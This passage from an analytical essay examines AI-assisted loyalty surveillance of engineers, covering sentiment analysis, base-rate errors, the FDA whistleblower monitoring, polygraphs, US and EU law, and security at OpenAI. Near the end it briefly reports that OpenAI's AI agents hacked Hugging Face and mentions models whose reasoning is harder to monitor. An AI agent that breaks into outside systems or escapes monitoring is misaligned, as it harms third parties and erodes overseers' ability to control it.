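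People also disagree about what loyalty means. Suppose the satellite engineer tells a congressional committee about a safety fault that her managers want to ignore. Reviewers might disagree about whether to label her disloyal to the project or loyal to the public, and more training data would not settle which label was right.

### The tone of messages

An employer could avoid some of these difficulties by searching for hostile remarks instead of disloyalty itself. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* described what may have been such a search at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Two people with knowledge of the matter said Trump appointees had told EPA managers that DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was using AI to monitor staff communications, including Microsoft Teams, for language hostile to Trump or Musk. The appointees also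 said it would look for people whose work did not fit the administration's mission. A third source had heard the same about hostile language.

Reuters could not confirm that the AI was in use. After the story appeared, the EPA said it was looking at AI to make the agency more efficient, but was not using it "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE". The agency did not directly address whether AI was monitoring staff. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to the reporters. The evidence that managers were warned is therefore much better than the evidence that the software existed.

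If the account is accurate, this was loyalty surveillance, because someone could insult Musk on Teams without leaking or damaging anything. According to one source, a manager told staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do". A warning like that can make people more guarded even if no monitoring software is running. If it is running, their caution also leaves less for it to analyze.

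Software can find openly hostile language. In Flynt's simulated firm, all ten language models identified Tasha, the disgruntled employee, although her resentful messages were scripted and she also behaved oddly in other ways. But tone is a poor guide to what someone will do, so a model can interpret a message correctly and still misjudge the person who wrote it. An engineer who writes "I hate this launch" may work all weekend to save it, while one who writes "I have some reservations about the test" may have already decided to stop.

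The Pentagon has been working on sentiment analysis, which estimates people's feelings from their words, since at least 2019. Military Times reports that the Air Force, DCSA and university laboratories were developing it along with models to detect "deceptive speech". An early Air Force model was trained on text from Twitter, Reddit and other sources, partly so that it could process slang. Such a model may be less accurate on engineers' work messages, because engineers write to colleagues on a system that warns them about monitoring at each logon, while Reddit users often write to strangers under made-up names.

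An undated DCSA slide sets a goal of interpreting an interviewee's feelings with 75 percent accuracy. Suppose a tool for workplace messages were that accurate for both contented and unhappy people, and 1,000 of a laboratory's 5,000 engineers were unhappy. It would correctly flag 750 unhappy engineers but also flag 1,000 contented ones, so more than half of the people it flagged would be contented.

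The same tool could still measure morale across the laboratory. If an analyst knew its error rates, this formula would give the true share of unhappy staff:

estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The tool flagged 1,750 people, or 35 percent, so the estimated share of unhappy engineers is (0.35 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 20 percent. A leader could learn that a fifth of his engineers were unhappy, or that the share had doubled since he announced a new project, without learning who they were. That might be enough to make him postpone an order. But the estimate is sensitive to the error rates. If the tool flagged 30 percent of contented people and the analyst assumed 25 percent, the estimate would rise to 28 percent.

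A vendor of software that scores the tone of workplace chat could show that its scores for whole departments match staff surveys, which would be useful to an employer worried about morale. That would not show that the software can identify an engineer who will refuse an order, and no vendor appears to have published a test of whether it can.

### Contacts and shared documents

An engineer who is careful about her tone still has to contact other people if she wants them to join her. Records of who messages whom take up little space and can show a change even when the employer cannot read the messages. If she suddenly begins writing to four people on other teams every evening, she may be organising something, or she may have joined a new project or the company football team. The plotters in the ADAMS tests also copied files, so those results don't show that contacts alone would have been enough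 to detect them.

Documents provide firmer evidence. A log can show who opened a memo, and a shared draft may record who wrote each comment. A petition lists its supporters by name, but by the time they sign, they have already found one another. A leader who wanted to intervene early would need the petition's draft, or the messages in which two or three people first discussed writing it.

The Food and Drug Administration obtained material of this kind without any AI. From 2007, scientists in its medical devices centre complained that managers were pressing them to approve devices they considered unsafe. They took their concerns to Congress, President-elect Obama's transition team and the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. Confidential details of devices under review also reached the press. In October 2009, after a reporter quoted an internal memo, the centre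 checked who had opened the files. According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), the check found only one person who had opened them without a valid reason.

That person was Robert Smith, a medical officer and one of the scientists who had complained. In March 2010 the *New York Times* quoted him in an article about a General Electric scanner, and the company's lawyers protested to the FDA. On 22 April the FDA put a commercial program, Spector 360, on his work computer. The program took a screenshot every five seconds and recorded his keystrokes. The FDA also copied the computer's memory and, at times, the contents of personal drives he had plugged in, including deleted files.

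An executive at the centre supplied a short list of search terms, and staff looked through tens of thousands of screen images by hand. An interim report that June described Smith's emails with journalists, Congress and a watchdog group. Surveillance of Smith, a known critic, had led the FDA to his colleagues. It was already monitoring a second scientist by then, and it now added three more. It declined to renew Smith's contract, although managers had also complained about his performance. The agency had ended all the monitoring by October 2011, and the monitoring became public when Smith and others sued in January 2012.

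Two official reviews in February 2014 drew different conclusions. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), which staff prepared for two senior Republicans, concluded that the agency had disregarded its employees' right to communicate with Congress, the Office of Special Counsel and their own lawyers. The material the FDA collected included draft whistleblower complaints with notes in the margins. The staff also found that about 80,000 captured documents did not reveal who had leaked to the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. One reason may be that the FDA mostly watched what the scientists did after the leaks it was investigating.

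The HHS Office of Inspector General considered the FDA's concern about leaks reasonable. It found no evidence that the agency had aimed the software at messages to Congress or the media, which were captured because the software recorded everything on the screen. But it faulted the agency for not working out the legal limits on monitoring beforehand. House Democrats cited these findings when they defended the monitoring, according to AP's *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014). FDA officials stressed that they had watched only five scientists they suspected of leaking, according to California Healthline's *FDA Tracked Staff Emails on Medical Device Review*.

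The two reviews are easier to reconcile on the leaks than on the motive. The centre believed it had caught employees disclosing company secrets by email in July or August 2010, but that would not show who gave documents to the *New York Times* months earlier. The scientists believed their managers wanted revenge, and RAPS, an association for regulatory specialists, relayed evidence from the *New York Times* of an "enemies" list at the agency. The inspector general's finding makes deliberate targeting of the scientists' contacts with Congress less likely, but it does not rule out hostility to the scientists.

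The agency's search for leaked documents produced a record of lawful dissent, whatever its managers intended, because the employees it suspected of leaking were people it already knew as critics. According to RAPS, Special Counsel Carolyn Lerner warned that monitoring employees' emails to her office or Congress could deter them from reporting important problems.

Today a language model could do the reading that FDA staff did by hand. House and Senate staff recommended filtering out protected messages, and an agency could do this by instructing the model to skip anything addressed to a lawyer or to Congress. But the agency could as easily instruct the model to collect those messages, and few people outside the monitoring office could tell which instruction it had given.

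### Interviews and lie detectors

An employer can also ask people directly. Marcus, in *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*, relays a 2025 *New York Times* report that the FBI had polygraphed dozens of its staff and asked one senior employee whether they had said anything negative about the director, Kash Patel. The FBI declined to comment. When senators asked Patel about a later set of tests on 12 May 2026, he replied, "I don't order any polygraph tests". People familiar with those tests told the *New York Times* that he had ordered them, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The accounts rely on anonymous sources, but a question about criticising the director concerns loyalty rather than security.

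The Pentagon began polygraph tests in the summer of 2026 after an apparent breach of security, when journalists reported that the war with Iran was using up important munitions. *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*, by Swan, Entous and Haberman, reports that investigators asked officers and civilian employees whether they had given classified information to the press. Two officials told CBS News that nobody failed the questions about leaking (*Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*), so either the examiners had not tested the leaker or the polygraph missed him.

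Officials said the tests were also meant to frighten anyone who might leak in future, according to The Daily Beast's *Paranoid Pete Takes Pentagon Leak Hunt to Bonkers Next Level*, which relayed the newspaper's account. The Pentagon said only that it takes leaks extremely seriously and does not comment on investigations. Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, argues that polygraphs used this way serve mainly to intimidate people and extract confessions, according to Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026). An inaccurate polygraph can still do this if the person being tested believes it might be accurate.

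A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while someone answers neutral and pointed questions. Lying can change all of these, but so can fear or grief. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) describes the case of Emmanuel Mervilus, whom police accused of robbery in 2006. He volunteered for a polygraph to prove his innocence, but his mother died in the days before the test, and he failed it. A jury convicted him, and an appeals court later found that misplaced faith in the polygraph had influenced the jurors.

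In 2003 a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found only limited and weak evidence that polygraphs work for security screening. The American Polygraph Association claims 80 to 94 percent accuracy. The Defense Department has about 2.8 million employees, according to Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l'IA*, so testing all of them would produce about 168,000 wrong results even at 94 percent accuracy. People can also train themselves to beat the test, for example by stepping on a tack hidden in a shoe during the neutral questions so that their reactions to the pointed ones look normal.

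DCSA wants to improve polygraph tests with AI scoring and contactless sensors through a project called Polygraph+. The agency requested $6.42 million for the project for fiscal year 2027, but Congress had not approved the request by late September 2026. Software could make scoring more consistent. However, Kyri Kotsoglou, a law professor at Northumbria, objects that nobody knows for certain who lied in past tests, so a new pattern in the data may be unrelated to lying.

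Researchers can reliably label which statements are lies when they tell volunteers to lie in a laboratory. In July a Pentagon official told Defense News that the Pentagon's deception and sentiment models were trained mainly on data from laboratory studies with volunteers, according to Military Times. But an engineer in a real interview could lose her career even if she tells the truth, whereas a volunteer who lies about a harmless matter risks very little.

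An earlier DCSA project drew on EyeDetect, a commercial system that calculates a "credibility score" from pupil size and eye movements. Trials at the Defense Intelligence Agency had mixed results, but DCSA then paid for a government-owned version of the scoring software. By 2025 the agency had moved nearly $8 million, most of the programme's funding, to a new platform for DITMAC, the Defense Department's central analysis centre. The platform is supposed to combine insider-threat reports with continuous vetting alerts. Biometric Update interprets this as a sign that ideas from the eye-tracking work are moving into the platform, though the transfer does not prove that the platform will use eye data. As of 2025, no government-wide directive authorised adjudicators to use eye data as evidence.

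In a statement to reporters around the beginning of October 2026, DCSA ruled out language models and the analysis of faces and voices. It also said that neither the Air Force nor the university that had drafted the chart of a computer-generated interviewer was taking part in the current polygraph research. But the statement did not cover the "deceptive speech" models, and DCSA declined to say more about the project's scope. The statement is therefore good evidence about one project but provides little evidence about the rest of the Pentagon's work on deception.

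The scientists' objections would apply to any of these methods. Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University Rotterdam told reporters that no sign of lying appears in everyone every time. David Markowitz, a communication researcher at Michigan State, doubts claims of 75 percent accuracy because people do not detect lies that well and AI systems often reflect human judgement. The Justice Department has warned that emotion-recognition software can discriminate against capable workers with intellectual or developmental disabilities.

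Even a perfect lie detector would not measure loyalty unless the examiner asked the right question. An engineer with doubts about her project could truthfully say she had never leaked anything. If the examiner asked whether she would refuse an order to deploy it, she might truthfully answer that she didn't know.

### When a fifth of the staff object

Suppose that software could nevertheless detect disaffection with moderate accuracy, and that 1,000 of a laboratory's 5,000 engineers were disaffected. If it flagged 70 percent of them and 10 percent of the other 4,000, it would produce 700 correct flags and 400 false ones, so about 64 percent of the flags would be right. In the search for rare spies, fewer than 1 in 100 alerts was right, even though that test made far fewer mistakes.

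Acting on the list would be much harder than compiling it. The laboratory would have to remove 1,100 people, or 22 percent of its engineers, including 400 who were not disaffected. If replacing each one cost $300,000, the figure assumed for a wrongly dismissed engineer, the total would be $330 million. Another 300 disaffected engineers would remain, assuming the removals made nobody else disaffected.

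A stricter test would produce a more manageable list. If it detected only 20 percent of the disaffected engineers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, it would flag 240 people, and 83 percent of the flags would be right. But it would miss 800 disaffected engineers.

The leader might care less about disaffection than about who would act on it. Many people who dislike a project keep working on it, and only a few would try to persuade others to stop. If the software were equally accurate at detecting each group, the results would be:

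| Who the leader wants to find | Number among 5,000 engineers | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaffected | 1,000 | 700 | 400 | 64% |
| Would join a refusal | 200 | 140 | 480 | 23% |
| Would start one | 20 | 14 | 498 | 3% |

The group sizes in the lower two rows are assumptions, but the pattern holds for similar numbers. Potential organisers are nearly as hard to pick out as spies because they are also rare. They may be harder to detect because many have not yet done anything.

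A leader who already knew of one critic could get more accurate results by testing her close contacts first, as the FDA did when it moved from Smith to his colleagues. If half of those contacts shared her doubts, the original test would be right for 88 percent of the people it flagged. This would help the leader find people who agreed with her, but not necessarily the person most likely to organise them. That could be a respected colleague who has never put a complaint in writing, rather than an engineer who complains every day but has no followers.

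## What the law allows and forbids

American law does little to stop a government agency from reading what staff write on its computers. It sets firmer limits on what the agency may do to them afterwards, which matters because a list of likely dissenters is of little use to a leader who cannot act on it. But many of those limits no longer hold when the agency acts against someone's security clearance. Employees' rights also depend heavily on who employs them. The satellite engineer works for a contractor, so she has some rights that a federal employee lacks, but not all the rights that a federal employee has.

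### Reading and keeping messages

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), the Supreme Court accepted that public employees can have some privacy at work, but it also let public employers search without a warrant for work-related reasons, as long as the search is reasonable.

Consent forms and banners remove most of the remaining privacy. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the monitoring agreements that cleared employees sign warn that the agency may use what it records against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. Courts have generally held that people who receive such warnings have no reasonable expectation of privacy on the network. The Fourth Amendment does not bind private companies.

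The banners refer to monitoring for "lawful" purposes. An engineer could argue that searching for people who dislike the head of the agency is not a lawful purpose, but only if she found out about the search.

Executive Order 13587 created the insider-threat programmes. Under section 7(e), they "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower law protects. This rules out one kind of loyalty surveillance, but under section 7(i) nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, and a president can revoke it by signing another. The protection covers only disclosures, so it would not apply to a chat in which two engineers agree that their project is wrong.

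The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closest to a direct ban on loyalty surveillance. A federal agency may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless a statute or the person concerned authorises it, or the records are relevant to authorised law enforcement. A file on which engineers had signed a petition would probably break this rule, and an engineer harmed by it could sue for damages if the agency had acted wilfully. Only Congress can repeal the Act. An agency could still try to use the law-enforcement exception by calling the file part of a leak investigation. The FDA's monitoring of its scientists began as a leak investigation.

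People usually cannot sue over surveillance just because they fear being watched. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit by people who objected to Army surveillance of civilians' political activity, because they could show only that it discouraged them from speaking, not that the Army had harmed them or was about to.

### Whistleblowers and clearances

Federal law protects most civil servants who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a serious danger to public safety. They can report before any harm has occurred, according to POGO, a watchdog group. The law also protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. This is the closest thing they have to a right to refuse, but it does not cover refusing lawful work on moral grounds, and employees take a risk if they misjudge the law. Separate rules apply to staff of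 the intelligence agencies.

In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against whistleblowers, and an appeals court let the dismissal take effect. A year later the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) finalised Schedule Policy/Career, a new job category for career staff who influence policy. These employees lose most of their rights to appeal against dismissal. Their own agencies will also set the policies for investigating retaliation against them, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). The article quotes the argument that nobody can run an organisation whose staff refuse to carry out the administration's lawful orders.

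An engineer whose clearance is revoked loses any job that requires one, so a superior who can have it revoked may not need to dismiss her for what she said. President Obama banned this form of retaliation against whistleblowers in Presidential Policy Directive 19 (2012), and Congress passed a similar ban in 2014. An employee can appeal within her agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case. The agency head must consider the panel's recommendation but need not follow it, and the statute gives the employee no right to go to court.

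A president could rescind the directive but not the statute, and could weaken both by replacing the inspectors general. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

The courts' reluctance to intervene goes back to the case of Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base in Washington state that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. The board could check only whether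 the job required one and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure. The justices reasoned that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and that a clearance decision is a prediction about someone's future behaviour that outsiders are poorly placed to second-guess.

*Egan* concerned the powers of one board, and the justices left Congress free to allow more review, but lower courts have applied the decision widely. In April 2026 a federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a suit by a former Homeland Security employee who said his clearance had been delayed in retaliation for complaining of disability discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

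The government now claims even more freedom from review. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. A judge restored it that December and called the revocation "retribution" (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance*, 2025). Other judges blocked the president's sanctions against four law firms, which included suspending their lawyers' clearances.

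The government appealed in all five cases, and the appeals court in Washington heard them on 14 May 2026. A government lawyer told the judges that courts could not review a revocation even if the president had based it on race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). The only remedies he offered were impeachment, elections and new legislation (Law & Crime, *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*). The judges did not say when they would rule. If they accept the argument, a president could revoke the clearance of every engineer who signed a petition, and no court could review the decision.

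Courts have been more willing to enforce procedure. In July 2026 another appeals court upheld an order requiring the CIA and ODNI to allow appeals by officers they had fired over diversity assignments, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. An appeal forces an agency to defend its reasons but does not guarantee that anyone gets their job back.

### Free speech at work

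The First Amendment limits how the government may punish its employees for what they say. Courts ask whether the employee spoke as a citizen or as part of her job, whether the subject was of public concern, and whether her interest in speaking outweighs the government's interest in operating efficiently.

*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) narrowed this protection. A prosecutor had written a memo questioning the basis for a search warrant, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the memo because writing it was part of his job. An engineer at a government laboratory who sent her manager a safety memo would probably be unprotected for the same reason, but a letter to a newspaper that revealed no secrets might be protected. Collective refusal fares poorly under the test because it works by disrupting the employer's operations.

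A president cannot change this test, because it comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution. But a lawsuit can take years, so a leader who needed his engineers to stay quiet for six months could achieve that even if he later lost in court.

### Refusing together

The law on acting together differs sharply between the government's own staff and those of its contractors:

| | Federal employee | Contractor's employee |
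|---|---|---|
| Strike | A crime, with up to a year and a day in prison, and a bar to federal employment | Usually lawful, but the employer may hire permanent replacements |
| Deliberate slowdown | Managers can punish it as misconduct | Managers can usually punish it |
| Petition about safety or hours | Some protection under free-speech and union law | Protected |
| Petition about what the project is for | Depends on the free-speech test | Uncertain, and weaker if it has no link to working conditions |
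| Employer spies on organising | Can be illegal where union law still applies | Illegal |

The government enforced the strike ban in 1981, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. Members of the armed forces risk much harsher punishment, since military law can treat a joint refusal to obey orders as mutiny.

The satellite engineer's rights come from the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects "concerted activities" by most private-sector workers, with or without a union. Her employer may not spy on such activity or give staff the impression that it is. Routine security monitoring is usually lawful, but an alert triggered by the word "petition" would be hard to defend. The Act does not protect supervisors, so a team leader who joined the refusal could lose her job.

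The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, can order an employer to reinstate someone with back pay but cannot fine the employer for spying. The Board also depends on the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its members, so for most of that year it had too few members to decide cases. In February 2025 its acting general counsel withdrew his predecessor's guidance on electronic monitoring at work.

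Many federal staff have also lost union rights. The law that lets federal staff bargain through unions allows the president to exclude agencies that mainly do intelligence or national security work. In March 2025 President Trump used this power to exclude most of the Defense Department, but also the Department of Veterans Affairs and much of the EPA. Unions estimate that the order affected about a million workers. Appeals courts allowed it to take effect while lawsuits continued. Excluded staff lose their bargaining rights and their access to the labour authority that would hear a complaint about spying on their union. Congress could restore both.

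None of these protections stops the government from revoking a clearance. If it revoked the satellite engineer's clearance after she organised a lawful petition, her company could dismiss her because her job requires one.

### The suitability rule of June 2026

The government can also remove staff who have no clearance. "Suitability" is its term for whether someone's character and conduct make them fit for a federal job. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) used to apply it mainly to applicants, and could act against established employees only if they had lied to get the job. A rule that took effect on 30 July 2026 (5 CFR 731) lets OPM remove employees for what they do after they are hired. The rule covers more than 1.35 million people, according to Government Executive (2026).

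If continuous vetting reveals that a federal engineer has been arrested for fraud, her agency must confirm what happened before the agency head or a deputy can refer her to OPM. OPM then gives her 30 days' notice and a chance to reply in writing. If OPM decides against her, the agency must remove her within five working days. OPM can also bar her from most federal jobs for up to three years, and resigning does not necessarily prevent this. OPM's *Implementation Guide* (2026) suggests a referral when the agency does not want someone to "simply resign and reappear" elsewhere.

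Under a second rule, in force since September 2026, she can appeal only to OPM itself. eCFR's *Suitability and Fitness* requires OPM to assign the appeal to staff who had no part in the original decision, and the government has to prove its charges. The rule bars judicial review of the result, but she may still complain to bodies such as the Office of Special Counsel. Employees dismissed under the ordinary procedure can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board and then to a court.

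OPM may consider ten factors, which do not include disloyalty or dissent. One covers attempts to overthrow the government, but only by force. The regulation also forbids decisions that break the civil service laws, which bar discrimination over political affiliation. An engineer who merely tells colleagues that she dislikes a project should therefore be safe.

Refusing an order carries more risk. The first factor, misconduct in employment, has an open-ended list of examples, so an agency could argue that disobedience qualifies. The same factor covers people who will not certify that they are complying with a non-disclosure agreement. According to OPM's *Suitability Executive Agent*, that provision does not apply to disclosures protected by whistleblower law. The tenth factor covers any legal bar to holding the job, such as the ban on strikers. Because the regulation also lists executive orders,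 a president could try to create another bar by issuing one.

Jenny Mattingly of the Partnership for Public Service, a group that works to improve the civil service, calls the new criteria "very broad in some respects" and fears they will make it easier to politicise removals (Government Executive's *OPM finalizes 'Nixonian' rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings* (2026)). She also doubts OPM has the staff to handle all its new powers. POGO's *Behind the New Rule That's the Latest Attack on Public Servants* predicts more retaliation and less protected speech. These are forecasts about a rule that has been in force only since July. The rule does not make dissent an offence, but the head of an agency and the director of OPM, both presidential appointees, can now remove an employee without review by the outside board that used to hear such appeals.

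The rule would not apply directly to the satellite engineer, because OPM cannot take suitability actions against contractors' staff. Her agency could still find her unfit to work on its contract, and she would have no right to the appeal that federal employees get.

### Europe's ban on emotion recognition

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission interprets "safety" as protecting life and health, so an employer could not use the exception to look for thieves or leakers.

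The United States has no comparable federal ban. A 1988 law stops most private employers from using lie detectors, but it exempts the government, which may also test the staff of many defence contractors.

The European ban on AI that infers employees' emotions covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. An employer could not use an AI interviewer that judged an engineer's emotions from her voice, but the ban would not stop the employer from inferring anger from the words of her messages or searching her chats for hostile remarks. However, EU data protection law restricts the use of information about political opinions or union membership.

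The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. A European company that made commercial satellites would have to obey the ban, but a defence ministry could claim the exclusion to scan its engineers' faces for signs of resentment. Repealing the Act would take the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states, so no single government can do it, but each would be the first to judge what its own security required.

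## Monitoring of engineers at AI companies

Most engineers who build frontier AI (the most capable current systems) hold no security clearance, so DCSA does not search court records for them. No government directive requires anyone to capture their screens unless they do classified work. Their employers can still monitor them closely, because an AI company controls its engineers' laptops, chat channels and building.

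### What a laboratory can record

Suppose an engineer at an AI laboratory has come to think that her project is dangerous. Her employer could hold these records about her:

| Record | What it captures | What it might show if she planned a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Code and documents she opens | Interest in a project that isn't hers |
| Work email and chat | What she writes, and to whom | Her doubts, if she writes them there |
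| Internal AI tools | Her questions and the answers | A draft petition, or a question about her contract |
| Badges and cameras | Where she is and who is nearby | Meetings, but not what people say in them |
| Lists of staff on restricted projects | What she may see and discuss | Who knows enough about a project to object to it |

Internal AI tools are the newest source of monitoring data and may be the most revealing. People ask an assistant things they would hesitate to ask a colleague, and their employer can log every question. An AI company may also run the chatbot its engineers use at home, but privacy law and its promises to customers limit what it can do with those conversations.

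The law against spying on staff who organise applies to AI companies, but it doesn't stop them from keeping records of staff activity for security. The companies publish little about which records they routinely read. Most of what outsiders know comes from prosecutions, leaks and disputes, which show what a company looked at after something had gone wrong.

### Restricted projects and open code at OpenAI

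OpenAI reportedly tightened its internal security in 2025. That July, TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* relayed a TechCrunch report that the company had limited which employees could work on sensitive projects or discuss them. It had done the same with an earlier model, o1, which only approved staff could talk about in shared parts of the office. According to the report, OpenAI had also moved some technology to offline computers, installed fingerprint scanners and blocked outside network connections unless someone approved them. OpenAI did not respond to TechRadar's questions.

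The reported aim was to stop foreign rivals from copying OpenAI's work. But restricting access to a project also limits dissent, because engineers who can't see what another team is building have less information to leak or object to.

Other accounts describe OpenAI as still quite open internally. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters, in a report NDTV carried in November 2026, that some staff had been warning leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, and had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools.

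OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. It said the shared repository does not contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI closed off certain projects and left most of its code open. The critics were anonymous, but an outside test supports part of what they said. In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and, according to the firm, reached internal systems, including the shared repository.

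The following month, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. That is a large share for a company racing its competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

Open access to files also makes monitoring harder. Where anyone may read anything, it is normal for an engineer to open another team's files, so an alert for it would mostly flag curious people. If the company restricts those files to 40 people, an attempt by anyone else to open them is much more suspicious.

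### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days. On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The account of his conduct below comes from the criminal complaint and other court papers, and no court has yet tested it.

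OpenAI gave its own technology much of the credit for identifying him. "We used our models to understand the device and where it had come from," a spokesperson said, adding that this had identified the employee who planted it. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* sets out the evidence in the complaint, much of which is more ordinary:

- **Existing cameras** showed Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. The room itself had no camera when someone installed the recorder.
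- **A new camera**, which OpenAI added after the discovery, filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television.
- **A bag** that he had left unattended elsewhere in the building held his wallet, his identification and another recorder.
- **An internal productivity tool** had received questions from him about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.

National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* adds that investigators found a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife that contained questions about building and hiding recording equipment. They said the account shared several identifiers with his. The published reports do not name the chatbot. According to Reuters, Alfozan had also used a staff AI tool at OpenAI to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and a Saudi royal had tried to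 recruit him for a new AI venture. The complaint does not establish that the Saudi government took part.

The case is weak evidence that AI was necessary, because the new footage and the bag would have pointed to him without it. OpenAI's claim could still be true if a model searched hours of footage, or thousands of questions to the productivity tool, and gave investigators his name before the new camera filmed anything. But OpenAI has not said what its models did or when they identified him.

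The recorder case is even weaker evidence that AI can find a threat in advance. AP and National Herald mention no alert about the engineer's questions before staff found the recorder. After the discovery, investigators knew the room and the approximate date, which narrowed the search from thousands of employees to the few who had been nearby. Software trying to predict a refusal would have no such starting point, and many employees ask an office assistant which meeting rooms are free, so that question alone would not single anyone out.

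*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. If the complaint in the bugging case is right, securing the conference room better might have helped more than analyzing what staff typed.

### Leaks and three dismissals

Press reports have also claimed that OpenAI used an internal AI tool to look for leakers. The company did not confirm this in its public statements about the recorder or the researchers it dismissed that autumn.

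It would be easy to build a tool that takes a news article from an investigator, finds internal documents containing the same facts, and lists the people who had opened them. The FDA did something similar by hand in 2009 when it checked who had opened a leaked memo. The method works best on restricted projects, where few people can open the documents. But it would miss a source who heard the information in conversation, and it might implicate a colleague who had only read the document.

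OpenAI dismissed the AI safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak around the beginning of October 2026. In the *Wall Street Journal*'s first report, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

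The researchers have described what the company told each of them:

- **Korbak** was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had investigated how OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face that summer. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
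- **Balesni** said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.
- **Wang** said the reason was her access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, relaying TechCrunch, reports her account that she asked the IT department to remove the access once she had finished, then opened a confidential email by accident and told the executive soon afterwards.

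On 8 October the dismissed researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's leadership, which Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes at length. They wrote that they had followed the company's working norms, had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", and were not the source of an article about new OpenAI models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

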